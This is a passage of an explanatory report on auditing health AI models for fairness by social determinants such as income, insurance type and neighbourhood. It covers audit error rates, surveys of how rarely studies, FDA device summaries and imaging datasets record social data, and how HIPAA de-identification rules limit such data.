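# Social determinants of health as fairness attributes in health AI: missing data, privacy limits and proxy measures

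## Social determinants and how a fairness audit uses them

Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people are born, live, learn, work and age that affect their health, such as income, schooling, housing and access to care. Most of them arise outside the clinic, but they affect who falls ill, who sees a doctor in time and what ends up in the medical records from which AI systems learn. A model that reads chest X-rays or predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital can do well on average and still fail some groups of patients more often than others. A fairness audit compares the model's performance across such groups. Auditors mostly form the groups from age, sex and race, which hospitals usually have on file. They rarely use income, insurance, education or neighbourhood, largely because those data are missing or hard to obtain.

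The usual American list of social determinants comes from Healthy People 2030, the federal government's set of health goals for the decade, which the Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) runs. It has five domains, which ODPHP's *Social Determinants of Health Workgroup* page names as follows (the examples are only illustrations):

- economic stability, for example a steady income
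- education access and quality, for example finishing high school
- health care access and quality, for example having insurance
- neighbourhood and built environment, for example safe housing
- social and community context, for example having friends or relatives nearby who can help

### Measuring the person and measuring the place

Researchers can measure many of these determinants at the level of the person or the area. A person-level measure describes the individual patient, such as household income, years of schooling or insurance type. An area-level measure is a statistic about the place where the patient lives, such as the median income of the neighbourhood. Some determinants exist at only one level. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) gives family dynamics as an example of a personal determinant, and air pollution and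 the unemployment rate as examples of community determinants. Income and education exist at both levels, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Insurance type is the person-level measure that US hospitals are most likely to hold, because they need it for billing. Two of the main types are public: Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private insurance comes mostly through an employer. "Self-pay" is a billing label for patients whose visit no insurer is paying for, most of whom are uninsured. According to the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*, private plans covered 66.1% of the population for at least part of 2024, Medicare 19.1% and Medicaid 17.6%. The shares overlap because one person can have two kinds of coverage or switch during the year. In *Health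 Insurance Coverage*, a report on a federal household survey, Briones and Cohen (2026) put the uninsured at 8.8% of the population, or 29.8 million people, between February and June 2026.

None of these labels is an accurate measure of income. Medicare mainly indicates age. Medicaid misses many poor people. Briones and Cohen found that 18.4% of adults below the federal poverty line had no insurance. The groups these labels identify also change with the law. Fortune (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that Medicaid changes enacted in 2025 could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade, so "Medicaid" in a dataset from 2030 may identify a somewhat different group of patients than in one from 2020.

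Using an area-level measure requires choosing the size of the area. The Census Bureau divides each county into census tracts and each tract into block groups. According to the Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary*, a block group generally has between 600 and 3,000 residents, and a tract between 1,200 and 8,000, ideally 4,000. ZIP codes do not fit into this hierarchy, and a single one can span two counties. The Postal Service created them to deliver mail, and each is a collection of delivery routes with no official boundaries. To publish statistics for ZIP codes, the bureau draws approximate areas called ZIP code tabulation areas. It assigns each inhabited census block (often a literal city block) to the ZIP code that most of its addresses use, as the Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* page explains.

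The table below gives the Census Bureau counts for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each average is the 2020 population, about 331 million, divided by the corresponding count.

| Area | Number in 2020 | Average residents |
|---|---|---|
| Block group | 239,780 | about 1,400 |
| Census tract | 84,414 | about 3,900 |
| ZIP code tabulation area | 33,642 | about 9,900 |
| County | 3,143 | about 105,000 |

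A county holds roughly 75 times as many people as a block group. Larger areas usually contain a wider mix of people, so their averages are a poor guide to any one resident.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor starts with a trained model and a test set of patients who were not in the training data and whose true outcomes the auditor knows. The auditor first chooses the fairness attribute, the patient characteristic that will define the groups. Insurance type already comes in categories, but someone has to choose the cut-off points for income. Yang and colleagues, who audited models predicting death and readmission among intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, divided age into four bands and community measures such as median household income into quartiles. The auditor then assigns each patient to one group and computes the same error rate for every group. The difference in that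 rate between two groups is the fairness gap.

There are several error rates to choose from. For a model that labels patients as sick or healthy, the two basic ones are:

- **False negative rate:** sick patients whom the model labels healthy, divided by all sick patients.
- **False positive rate:** healthy patients whom the model labels sick, divided by all healthy patients.

In diagnosis, the false negative rate is also the underdiagnosis rate. Some papers report recall, or sensitivity, which is one minus the false negative rate. The terms can be confusing in imaging research because a chest X-ray model may have an output for "no finding". A false positive on that output means the model has cleared a sick patient, so the false positive rate for "no finding" is also an underdiagnosis rate.

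An invented example shows why overall accuracy is not enough. It has 1,000 low-income and 1,000 higher-income patients, and 200 people in each group are sick.

| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, labelled sick | 140 | 180 |
| Sick, labelled healthy | 60 | 20 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 760 | 720 |
| Healthy, labelled sick | 40 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
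| Underdiagnosis rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 40 / 800 = 5% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, with 100 mistakes in each, but the kinds of mistake differ. Its mistakes on low-income patients are mostly missed disease, while those on higher-income patients are mostly false alarms. The fairness gap in underdiagnosis is 20 percentage points. A false alarm usually leads to a further test and some worry, but a missed disease can mean losing the chance of early treatment.

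The error rate an audit should compare depends on what the model is for. Yang and colleagues focused on the false positive rate, reasoning that wrongly flagging a patient as high-risk causes medical and economic harm. In a programme that offers extra nursing visits to everyone flagged, a false negative would be the more serious error because it leaves a patient who needs help without it.

Both rates also depend on a threshold. Most models produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and a person chooses the score at which a patient counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for demonstration and said that the right choice depends on the application and its costs. The gap between groups may be wider, narrower or reversed at a different threshold.

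Calibration concerns the scores themselves and needs no threshold. A model is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. An auditor can check this group by group. Suppose 20 in 100 of the higher-income patients with that score are sick, but 35 in 100 of the low-income patients are. The same number on the screen then means two different things, and a doctor who trusts it will underestimate the danger to the poorer patient. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Yang and colleagues also report. To get it, one sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the differences, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of patients in it:

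expected calibration error = Σ (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |observed frequency − average predicted risk|

A model can pass an audit on one of these measures and fail on another. If the disease is more common in one group than in the other, an imperfect model generally cannot be well calibrated in both groups and also have equal false negative and false positive rates. The auditor therefore has to say which kind of equality matters for the task, preferably before looking at the results.

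A gap between groups can also be due to chance. In the invented example, each underdiagnosis rate is based on 200 sick patients, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 12 to 28 points. With a tenth of the patients, the rates would be 6 missed out of 20 and 2 missed out of 20. The gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from below zero to above 40, so chance could not be ruled out. Yang and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the test set, recomputed each measure on each one and looked at how much the results varied. Splitting patients by several attributes at once, such as race and income, makes every group smaller and the estimates less certain.

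### Why race and sex may not be enough

One argument for auditing by social determinants is that they may be closer to the cause of a disparity. In the example, the model misses 30% of sick low-income patients and 10% of sick higher-income patients. Suppose these rates are the same for Black and white patients, but low-income people make up 70% of the sick Black patients and 30% of the sick white patients. The model will then miss 24% of sick Black patients (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10) and 16% of sick white patients (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10). An audit by race would find this gap of 8 points. The gap is real, and Black patients bear more of the harm, but the audit would not show that the model does worse on low-income patients of either race. A developer who responded by adding records from higher-income Black patients would probably fix very little.

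The other argument is that the usual categories hide some groups. If low-income people instead made up half of the sick patients in both racial groups, the miss rate would be 20% for each. The model would pass an audit by race because the gap would be zero, even though it would still miss three times as many low-income sick patients as others.

There is evidence from medicine that accounting for social determinants can reveal hidden disparities and change the ones seen between racial groups. Yang and colleagues cite primary care research in which patients with more social risk factors had lower odds of getting appropriate preventive care, such as mammograms and vaccinations, a pattern that race or sex alone would not have revealed. They also describe a meta-analysis of 47 studies of prostate cancer. Black patients died of the disease at a higher rate than white patients in studies that took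 little account of social determinants, but at a lower rate in studies that took more account of them. The two sets of studies may also differ in other ways, such as where the patients got their care. The meta-analysis measured patients' outcomes, not the errors of an AI model.

The claim that social determinants are "nearer the cause" is modest. A low income may affect an X-ray model's results only indirectly, through a later visit to the doctor, an older scanner or a sparser medical record, and auditing by income does not show which of these is responsible. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the strength of the causal evidence even for the link between social determinants and well-being. The case is for auditing by social determinants as well as by race and sex. Race remains relevant because ODPHP's *Social Determinants of Health* page lists racism and discrimination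 among the determinants, and a patient's income is weak evidence of how a doctor treated that patient.

### Two uses of an area-level measure

Hospitals seldom record income, so auditors often use the median income of the patient's census tract instead. They can use that figure for two quite different purposes.

When an auditor cannot find out whether a patient is poor, the income level of the patient's census tract can serve as a proxy, a recorded measure used in place of a missing one. The auditor assumes that someone from a poor tract is probably poor. This misclassifies a surgeon who rents a flat in a poor tract as low-income and a cleaner who lodges in a rich one as high-income. Enough of these errors will distort the gap that the audit reports. Testing the proxy means comparing it with what patients themselves earn.

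An area's median income can also describe the place where a patient lives. A surgeon in a poor district is not poor herself, but she lives with the district's air, bus service and distance from a clinic. ODPHP treats "place" as an influence on health because social, economic and physical conditions shape people's risks, habits and opportunities. Similarly, *A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing of social determinants* (Schappe, McElroy and colleagues, 2025) says that neighbourhood data can add information about living conditions, access to transport and community support to what a hospital knows about a patient. Median income is useful for this purpose if the surgeon's address is correct and current, the area is small enough to resemble her surroundings, and the figure fairly summarises the conditions that interest the auditor. Her own salary is not relevant here. If the auditor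 is concerned about air pollution, a pollution reading would be a better measure.

A table of error rates by neighbourhood income can show that a model misses more disease in patients from poor neighbourhoods, provided the addresses are accurate. Concluding that the model misses more disease in poor patients also requires assuming that a neighbourhood's income is a good guide to the patient's.

It is easy to move from a finding about places to an explanation about people. Yang and colleagues found a higher false positive rate among patients from communities where more workers commute by public transport. They hypothesize that these patients probably do not own a car and so have more trouble getting to care. But the communities were whole counties, which the team used instead of census tracts to lower the risk of identifying patients. All of them were in Massachusetts, which has 14 counties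 for about 7 million residents. A county's share of public transport commuters reflects its transport system and is very little evidence of whether a particular patient has a car.

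## Surveys of datasets, studies and device filings

Surveys have found that social data are scarce in published fairness studies, public summaries of AI medical devices and collections of medical images. The counts are less exact than they look, and several surveys did not cover social data at all.

### Published fairness studies

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Sixty-six (90%) grouped patients by demographic characteristics, chiefly sex (49 studies), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Only 14 (19%) used a socioeconomic characteristic. Six used insurance type, five used income and five used education, with some studies counted more than once.

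The 19% depends on which attributes count as socioeconomic. The reviewers included smoking and self-rated health, each of which appeared in one paper. If those papers used no other socioeconomic attribute, excluding them would leave 12 of the 73 papers, or 16%. The reviewers classed marital status and region or nationality as demographic, but others might call them social, which could raise the figure.

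The search terms matter more than the definitions. The reviewers searched only PubMed Central, a database of free full-text biomedical articles, for papers containing the exact phrase "bias mitigation". This search would miss a study that only measured the gap between Medicaid and privately insured patients, unless the paper happened to use that phrase. It would also miss papers that used only terms such as "health equity" or "disparities". Papers from computer science conferences, where much of the work on fairness appears, are mostly outside the database.

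It is unclear whether this makes the 19% figure too high or too low. Developers of mitigation methods like to test them on familiar public datasets, and Mahamadou and colleagues point out that the popular ones mainly contain legally protected characteristics such as race and sex. That would make social data look rarer than they are in fairness research as a whole. But biomedical authors often work with their own hospital's records, which include insurance, while computer scientists more often depend on public data, so adding the conference papers might lower the share. The 19% is best read as a rough figure for one kind of paper.

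The review did not record why researchers chose their groups. Its authors suspect that the available data strongly influenced the choice, and they cite earlier work in which researchers often gave this reason for their racial categories.

The same authors interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford about three AI tools, asking among other things who might be more likely to be harmed. One tool predicted which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home. Everyone interviewed about it mentioned patients with low socioeconomic status, such as people who were uninsured, short of money or without stable housing. A clinician and a group of patients also mentioned people with limited English, a group that none of the 73 papers had examined. The interviews covered only three tools at one health system, but people who know a tool seem to think of social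 groups readily when asked.

Two other surveys found that most studies do not report even race. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) found that 96 of 268 eye-disease studies (36%) reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covered 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 45 of the studies (8%) gave the racial or ethnic make-up of the test patients, and only eight of those also gave the product's performance by race. A study that leaves out race probably leaves out income too, but neither survey covered income, insurance or education. Walston and colleagues chose sex, age and race because earlier work had found that studies reported those most often.

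A good overall result can hide a large gap between groups, and Walston and colleagues work out the worst case with a short formula. In terms of sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the model catches, it is:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (the group's share of the sick patients)

The formula gives the lowest sensitivity a group could have by assuming that every missed patient belongs to that group. For a chest X-ray product with an overall sensitivity of 84%, tested on patients of whom 47% were women, the result is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or 66%. The product could therefore miss about a third of sick women and no sick men. The lower limit falls as the group gets smaller. If overall sensitivity is 90% and low-income patients make up a fifth of the sick people in a test set, sensitivity for them could be as low as 50%. If they make up a tenth, it could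 be zero. Real models are unlikely to perform this unevenly, but the overall figure cannot rule it out.

### Device filings

Companies that want to sell an AI medical device in the United States normally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the device, this summary may be the easiest place to find out who the company tested it on.

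Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found race or ethnicity data in 25 summaries (3.6%) and socioeconomic data in six (0.9%). The preprint's discussion section gives 14.5% and 0.6% instead, but these appear to be errors. Its results and abstract both give 3.6% for race, as does the abstract of the journal version, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*.

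The 0.9% includes every summary that gave socioeconomic data on the people in the test or on the intended users. The reviewers did not require a fairness audit comparing the device's errors across social groups.

Two reviews had a similar scope. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined almost the same list of devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the devices authorised in 2024.

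| Review | Devices | Any demographic data | Race or ethnicity | Socioeconomic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, from 1995 to 2023 | 22.1% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, from 1995 to July 2023 | no comparable figure | 4.5% | not counted |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | 45.8% (sex or race) | 15.5% | not counted |

The headline figures for "demographic" reporting are 22.1% (Muralidharan and colleagues), 4.5% (Lin and colleagues) and 15.5% (Almarie and colleagues), although the first two describe nearly the same devices. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as "demographic". Muralidharan and colleagues counted a summary that gave any such detail, including age alone. Lin and colleagues report "demographic characteristics" for 31 devices, but they sort all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities,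 so in effect they counted racial make-up. Their own results support this reading, because they found nearly twice as many devices (60) with performance broken down by subgroup, mostly by sex or age. Almarie and colleagues' abstract gives 15.5% as the share with "demographic data", but their results show that this is the figure for race or ethnicity. Counting sex as well brings it to 45.8%.

The figures are consistent when the comparison is limited to race and ethnicity. The two reviews of the older devices found 25 and 31 summaries that reported either one, a difference that could easily come from judgement calls in reading several hundred documents. The 2024 figure is about four times as high, so reporting seems to have improved. Lin and colleagues saw a similar increase in subgroup results, from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared since. However, Walston and colleagues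 found no clear evidence that newer journal articles about commercial products were more likely to report results by subgroup.

No such trend line exists for social data, because only Muralidharan and colleagues counted them. The review by Lin and colleagues gives some indication, since its reviewers looked for performance by race, sex, age "or other factors", which could have included income or insurance. Of the 60 devices with any breakdown, none had one by a social determinant, while 49 had one by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by body mass index, one by diabetes and one by skin tone.

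All these counts are based on public documents. A company may have given the FDA more information than the summary contains, or published more elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues found at least one journal article for 39% of the devices. The list of devices has also grown. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an article from August 2026, counts 1,357 devices, 1,059 of them in radiology. The only count of socioeconomic data covers about half of that total.

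### Public image collections

Academic researchers who audit imaging models mostly use a handful of large public datasets, so the fields in those datasets largely determine which audits are possible. The table covers six of these datasets.

| Collection | Age, sex, race | Social fields |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | through a separate database, MIMIC-IV | insurance type and language, through MIMIC-IV |
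| CheXpert | age and sex; race in a separate file | none |
| CheXpert Plus | age, sex, race and ethnicity | insurance type; need for an interpreter |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | age and sex | none |
| The Cancer Imaging Archive | varies by study | no standard field |
| UK Biobank | age, sex and ethnic background | household income band, qualifications, area deprivation score |

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) began during the Covid-19 pandemic and gathers scans from many US hospitals. It supplies patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity.

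**MIMIC-CXR** holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from a Boston hospital. The images come with the radiologists' reports and with files that connect each image to a coded patient, an examination and the staff involved (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-CXR Database*, 2024). There is no file of patient characteristics. Researchers have to get those from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from the same institution, where insurance type is in the table of hospital admissions.

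Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) explain in *MIMIC-IV* how to join the X-rays to the hospital records. Researchers match the coded patient number, which is the same in both, and then line up the dates. The hospital's data team moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount, but used the same shift for all of that patient's records, so an X-ray still falls within the right hospital stay. Insurance is missing for some of the X-rays because the join works only for patients with an admissions record, and 39% of the people in MIMIC-IV came to the emergency department and were never admitted.

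The insurance categories in MIMIC-IV depend on the release. Since July 2024 they have been Medicare, Medicaid, private, self-pay, no charge and other. Earlier releases grouped private insurance and self-pay under "other". An audit on one of those releases could not separate people with a job-based plan from people with no insurance, although the two groups are likely to differ greatly in income and access to care.

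**CheXpert**, a set of X-rays from Stanford, originally came with patients' age and sex. After researchers showed that models can predict race from medical images, Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) released patients' self-reported race as a separate download, *CheXpert Demo Data*. In 2024 a larger release of the same X-rays, CheXpert Plus, added the radiologists' reports and more patient information. The accompanying paper, *CheXpert Plus* (2024), lists insurance type and the need for an interpreter among the new fields. The release covers 64,725 people, according to AIMI's *CheXpert Plus* page.

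This makes CheXpert Plus one of the few datasets that give outside researchers both chest X-rays and insurance type. But according to the paper, the insurance type is the one on file in February 2024. Stanford took the X-rays between 2002 and 2017, so the insurance record is at least six years newer than the image, and sometimes more than twenty. Someone who had an X-ray in 2008 at the age of 55, while on Medicaid, would be about 71 in 2024 and very probably on Medicare. An audit would then count a patient who was poor at the time of the X-ray in a group defined mainly by age. Younger patients may have changed jobs, lost a plan or gained one. An auditor should expect more misclassification as the interval grows.

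**NIH ChestX-ray14** has 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health, with each patient's age and sex. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) audited several collections and had patients' race for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but not for the NIH images.

**The Cancer Imaging Archive** is a library of separate studies, and the information supplied with the scans depends on who uploaded them. Dulaney and Virostko (2024), in *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, checked all 189 studies in it in April 2023. Of the 179 that involved people, 77 reported sex, 75 age, 54 race and 44 ethnicity. Newer studies were more likely to include these details. They did not look for income, education or insurance.

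**UK Biobank**, the exception in the table, is a volunteer study rather than a hospital archive. It recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69, asked about their household income and qualifications in a touchscreen questionnaire, and later invited many of them back for scans. It also includes a deprivation score for the area where each person lived. Researchers have to apply for access. The main drawback for an audit is that participants are healthier than the British population as a whole and tend to live in less deprived areas. The dataset is therefore most likely to lack the poorest patients, for whom a model may well perform worst. Insurance type would also mean little because the National Health Service covers everyone.

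### Why images travel without social data

Imaging datasets lack social data partly because of the file format. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which combines the picture with a header. The header has fields for the patient's name, birth date and sex, and optional ones for ethnic group and occupation, but none for income or education. Staff rarely type these details in at the scanner. The software usually copies them from the hospital's scheduling system, so a detail missing there is unlikely to reach the image file.

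Hospitals record insurance type in their registration and billing systems, which are largely separate from the archive where radiologists keep their images. The MIMIC-CXR paper describes processing the health records, images and written reports largely independently, then combining them. A team that exports only the images and reports gets no insurance data, and adding it takes extra work with a different system.

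Data on income and education are harder to get, since most hospitals have no routine reason to ask about them. Some hospitals do screen patients for social problems with short questionnaires. *Realizing the potential of social determinants data in EHR systems* (Li, Mowery and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 324 articles on social data in electronic health records, 29 of them about screening tools. Most of those 29 used questionnaires written by the clinic or hospital itself. Common topics were housing, food, transport, stress and depression. The tools varied in length, and some were on paper while others were part of the electronic record. At Boston Medical Center, patients filled in a paper form and medical assistants typed in the answers.

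Answers to screening questionnaires about social needs can help a doctor refer a patient to a food bank. They are much less useful to an auditor comparing patients from several hospitals, because "housing problem" may mean different things in different questionnaires. The auditor also has no answers from patients who were never screened, and counting them as people without social needs would put some of the poorest patients in the wrong group.

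Doctors can also record social problems as diagnosis codes. In the international coding system used on US medical bills, codes Z55 to Z65 cover trouble with schooling, work, housing and money. Few clinicians use them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, found such a code in the 2019 claims of only about 1.6% of people in the traditional Medicare programme. Far more than 1.6% of older and disabled Americans have trouble with money or housing, so a missing code is almost no evidence about a patient's circumstances. Li and colleagues say more generally that patients and clinicians often talk about social problems, but clinicians seldom enter them in a structured field. What they do write down tends to end up in free-text notes.

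Medicare briefly pushed hospitals to do more screening for social needs. CMS added two measures to the quality-reporting programme that affects its payments to hospitals. The first was the share of adult inpatients screened for five needs: food, housing, transport, help with utility bills and safety from violence. The second was the share of screened patients who had each need. Reporting was voluntary for 2023 and compulsory for 2024. CMS then removed both measures in its hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2026, issued in summer 2025.

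In 2026, hospitals no longer have to report social screening to that programme. They can continue screening, and states, insurers or accrediting bodies may still ask for it. The loss for audits by income or education is limited, because neither was among the five needs and hospitals sent CMS percentages rather than individual patients' answers. But the national requirement gave hospitals a reason to build screening into their record systems, and without it the answers will probably remain patchy.

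Social data that a hospital holds can be lost when it prepares images for release. In MIMIC-CXR, random numbers replace patient numbers, dates are shifted, identifying text that the X-ray machine wrote into the image is blacked out, and underscores replace identifying words in the reports. Steps like these are largely a response to privacy law. They protect patients, but they also remove the address, which an outside researcher would need to look up the patient's census tract. After that, only the hospital can add a neighbourhood measure.

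*In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical imaging datasets, describes a trade-off between checking fairness and protecting privacy. Researchers need details about patients to check whether a model is fair, but each added detail can make patients easier to identify, even in a dataset without names.

Habit and software defaults also contribute to missing data. When researchers upload scans to The Cancer Imaging Archive, the de-identification step has an option to keep sex, age and ethnic group, but many uploads lack them. Dulaney and Virostko note that the National Institutes of Health funded many of the studies and requires reports on participants' race, ethnicity and sex, so some teams had probably collected the information but not uploaded it. They suggest keeping those fields by default. That would not help with income or education, which the upload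 step has no option to keep and the required reports do not cover.

The remedy therefore depends on which data field is missing. A hospital that wants to release insurance type with its images can link the two before it removes the patient numbers, preferably using the insurance in force on the day of the scan. For income and education, someone would first have to ask the patients. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend adding standard fields to the record for housing stability, interpreter use and more detailed insurance categories, and letting patients and staff help decide which other questions are worth asking for a given tool.

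## Privacy and anti-discrimination rules

US privacy law restricts some of the fields an auditor wants much more than others. A hospital can generally publish a patient's insurance type, schooling and income band with an X-ray, but it must remove almost everything about where the patient lives. European law protects data on ethnicity more strictly than data on income. The rules that might lead hospitals to check whether an AI system makes more errors for some groups mostly concern race, sex, age and disability, and the US government cut back two of those rules in 2026.

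### Sharing patient data under HIPAA

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, and covers health information that identifies a patient or reasonably could. Hospital staff can use full addresses to check the quality of the hospital's own care, which can include auditing an AI tool. Obstacles arise mainly when data are shared outside the hospital.

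Once a hospital has de-identified its records, the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer restricts them. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule, and its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to meet the de-identification standard.

Safe Harbor, the simpler of HIPAA's two de-identification methods, requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and all parts of dates except the year. The hospital must also remove every geographic unit smaller than a state, including the city, county, ZIP code and "their equivalent geocodes", which include census tract codes. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the ZIP codes that start with those digits have more than 20,000 residents in total. Otherwise, it must replace the digits with 000. In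 the 2000 census, 17 three-digit areas were too small, and HHS tells hospitals to use newer counts where they exist.

Three-digit ZIP codes are not much use to an auditor. The United States has roughly 900 three-digit ZIP code areas, so the average one has more than 350,000 residents, over three times as many as the average county. The median income of an area that large is a very weak guide to any patient's circumstances.

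Insurance type, income, education and race are not on the Safe Harbor list. A hospital must delete a patient's insurance membership number but can keep the word "Medicaid", so the list does not explain why a public dataset lacks insurance type. The hospital must also not actually know that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Very high incomes raise the same problem, which broad income bands mostly solve.

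The other way is to have a qualified expert determine, and document, that the risk of identification is "very small". HHS sets no numerical threshold for that risk, and it doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree or use a particular method. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information that recipient could look up. An expert can therefore approve finer geography in exchange for less detail elsewhere. HHS gives the example of a hospital that releases one file with detailed locations and five-year age bands, and another with coarse locations and exact ages, after the expert has checked that nobody could merge the two. The first file would suit an auditor studying neighbourhoods.

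Some of the expert's tools can damage an audit, though. A common standard, k-anonymity, requires every record to look the same as at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might know. To meet it, the expert may delete unusual records, which will often belong to the small groups that most need checking. The expert may also replace true values with slightly wrong ones. In an example table from HHS, the last digit of each ZIP code moves by up to three. This does little harm to an average across the whole file, but an auditor who used the altered ZIP code to look up neighbourhood income would get the figure for the wrong neighbourhood.

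HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set. It still counts as protected health information, but a hospital can share it without asking each patient. The hospital must remove direct identifiers such as names and sign a data use agreement with the recipient, according to the regulation reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, lists the permitted purposes as research, public health and health care operations. The recipient must promise to protect the data and not to identify or contact anyone in it.

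| Route | Location | Dates | Conditions for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | state, and three ZIP digits if the area has over 20,000 people | year only | none |
| Expert finding | whatever the expert judges safe | whatever the expert judges safe | none required, though the expert may want an agreement |
| Limited data set | town or city, state and full ZIP code; tract codes disputed | full dates | permitted purpose and signed agreement |

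Lawyers and review boards can read the limited data set rule as either banning or allowing tract codes. The rule bans postal address information except town or city, state and ZIP code. On the strict reading, a tract code is address information because it comes from the street address, and it is not one of the exceptions. The average tract also has fewer than half as many residents as the average ZIP code area, so permission to include ZIP codes does not imply permission to include tract codes. The looser reading relies on the list of banned items, which does not mention tract codes. The Safe Harbor list has a phrase about equivalent geocodes that this list lacks, so the drafters may have left it out on purpose.

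Universities have issued differing guidance. *Limited Data Set (LDS)*, from the CU Anschutz medical campus in Colorado, allows codes that the rule does not list as direct identifiers. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *A geocode is a HIPAA identifier* is stricter, although "geocode" can mean exact coordinates or an area's code. In *Compliance considerations in the geo-enrichment of an EHR data warehouse*, Abdallah, Bahroos and colleagues (2024) describe a University of Southern California project with 554,562 patients that treated tract codes as less risky than coordinates or block groups. However, the codes moved from a locked-down server into the university's protected database, a much smaller step than sharing them with outsiders. The team notes that institutions interpret HIPAA differently and advises others to consult their own compliance officials.

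This disagreement complicates audits across several hospitals. One hospital may supply tract codes and another only ZIP codes, so "neighbourhood income" would describe areas of different sizes in the same table.

HHS issued a new version of the Privacy Rule in November 2026. The main changes listed in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) concern transfers to health apps and patients' access to their own records, which providers will have to supply within 15 days instead of 30. The 2021 proposal that led to the new version included no changes to the two de-identification routes.

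### Why small areas identify people

A patient's sex, age band and ethnic group can narrow a tract of 4,000 people to a few candidates. About half the residents are of one sex, and a five-year age band holds roughly 6.5% of the population, so about 130 people share a given sex and age band. If the patient also belongs to an ethnic group that makes up 5% of residents, six or seven candidates remain. The table shows the same calculation for other areas.

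| Area | Residents | Same sex and age band | Also in a 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block group | 1,400 | about 46 | 2 |
| Census tract | 4,000 | 130 | 6 or 7 |
| ZIP code tabulation area | 9,900 | about 320 | 16 |
| Safe Harbor minimum | 20,000 | 650 | about 33 |
| County | 105,000 | about 3,400 | about 170 |

One more detail can be enough to identify the patient. Medicaid covers 17.6% of the population, so knowing that the patient is on Medicaid would leave about one matching person in the tract. This estimate uses averages and treats the characteristics as unrelated, although they are related. A tract where the group is mostly poor would have more matches, and in another tract the patient might be the only one.

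HHS points out that even when only one person matches a medical record, an outsider can't identify them without a source that includes names, such as a voter register, and some way to link the two. The chance of identifying someone depends heavily on how specific the data are. HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half.

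An outsider can sometimes learn private information about a person without matching them to a single record. If six records in a file could be a neighbour's and all six show the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that one of them is the neighbour's also knows the diagnosis.

An auditor who wants to check a model on older women of one ethnic group in poor neighbourhoods has to combine exactly these details.

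### Neighbourhood statistics as identifiers

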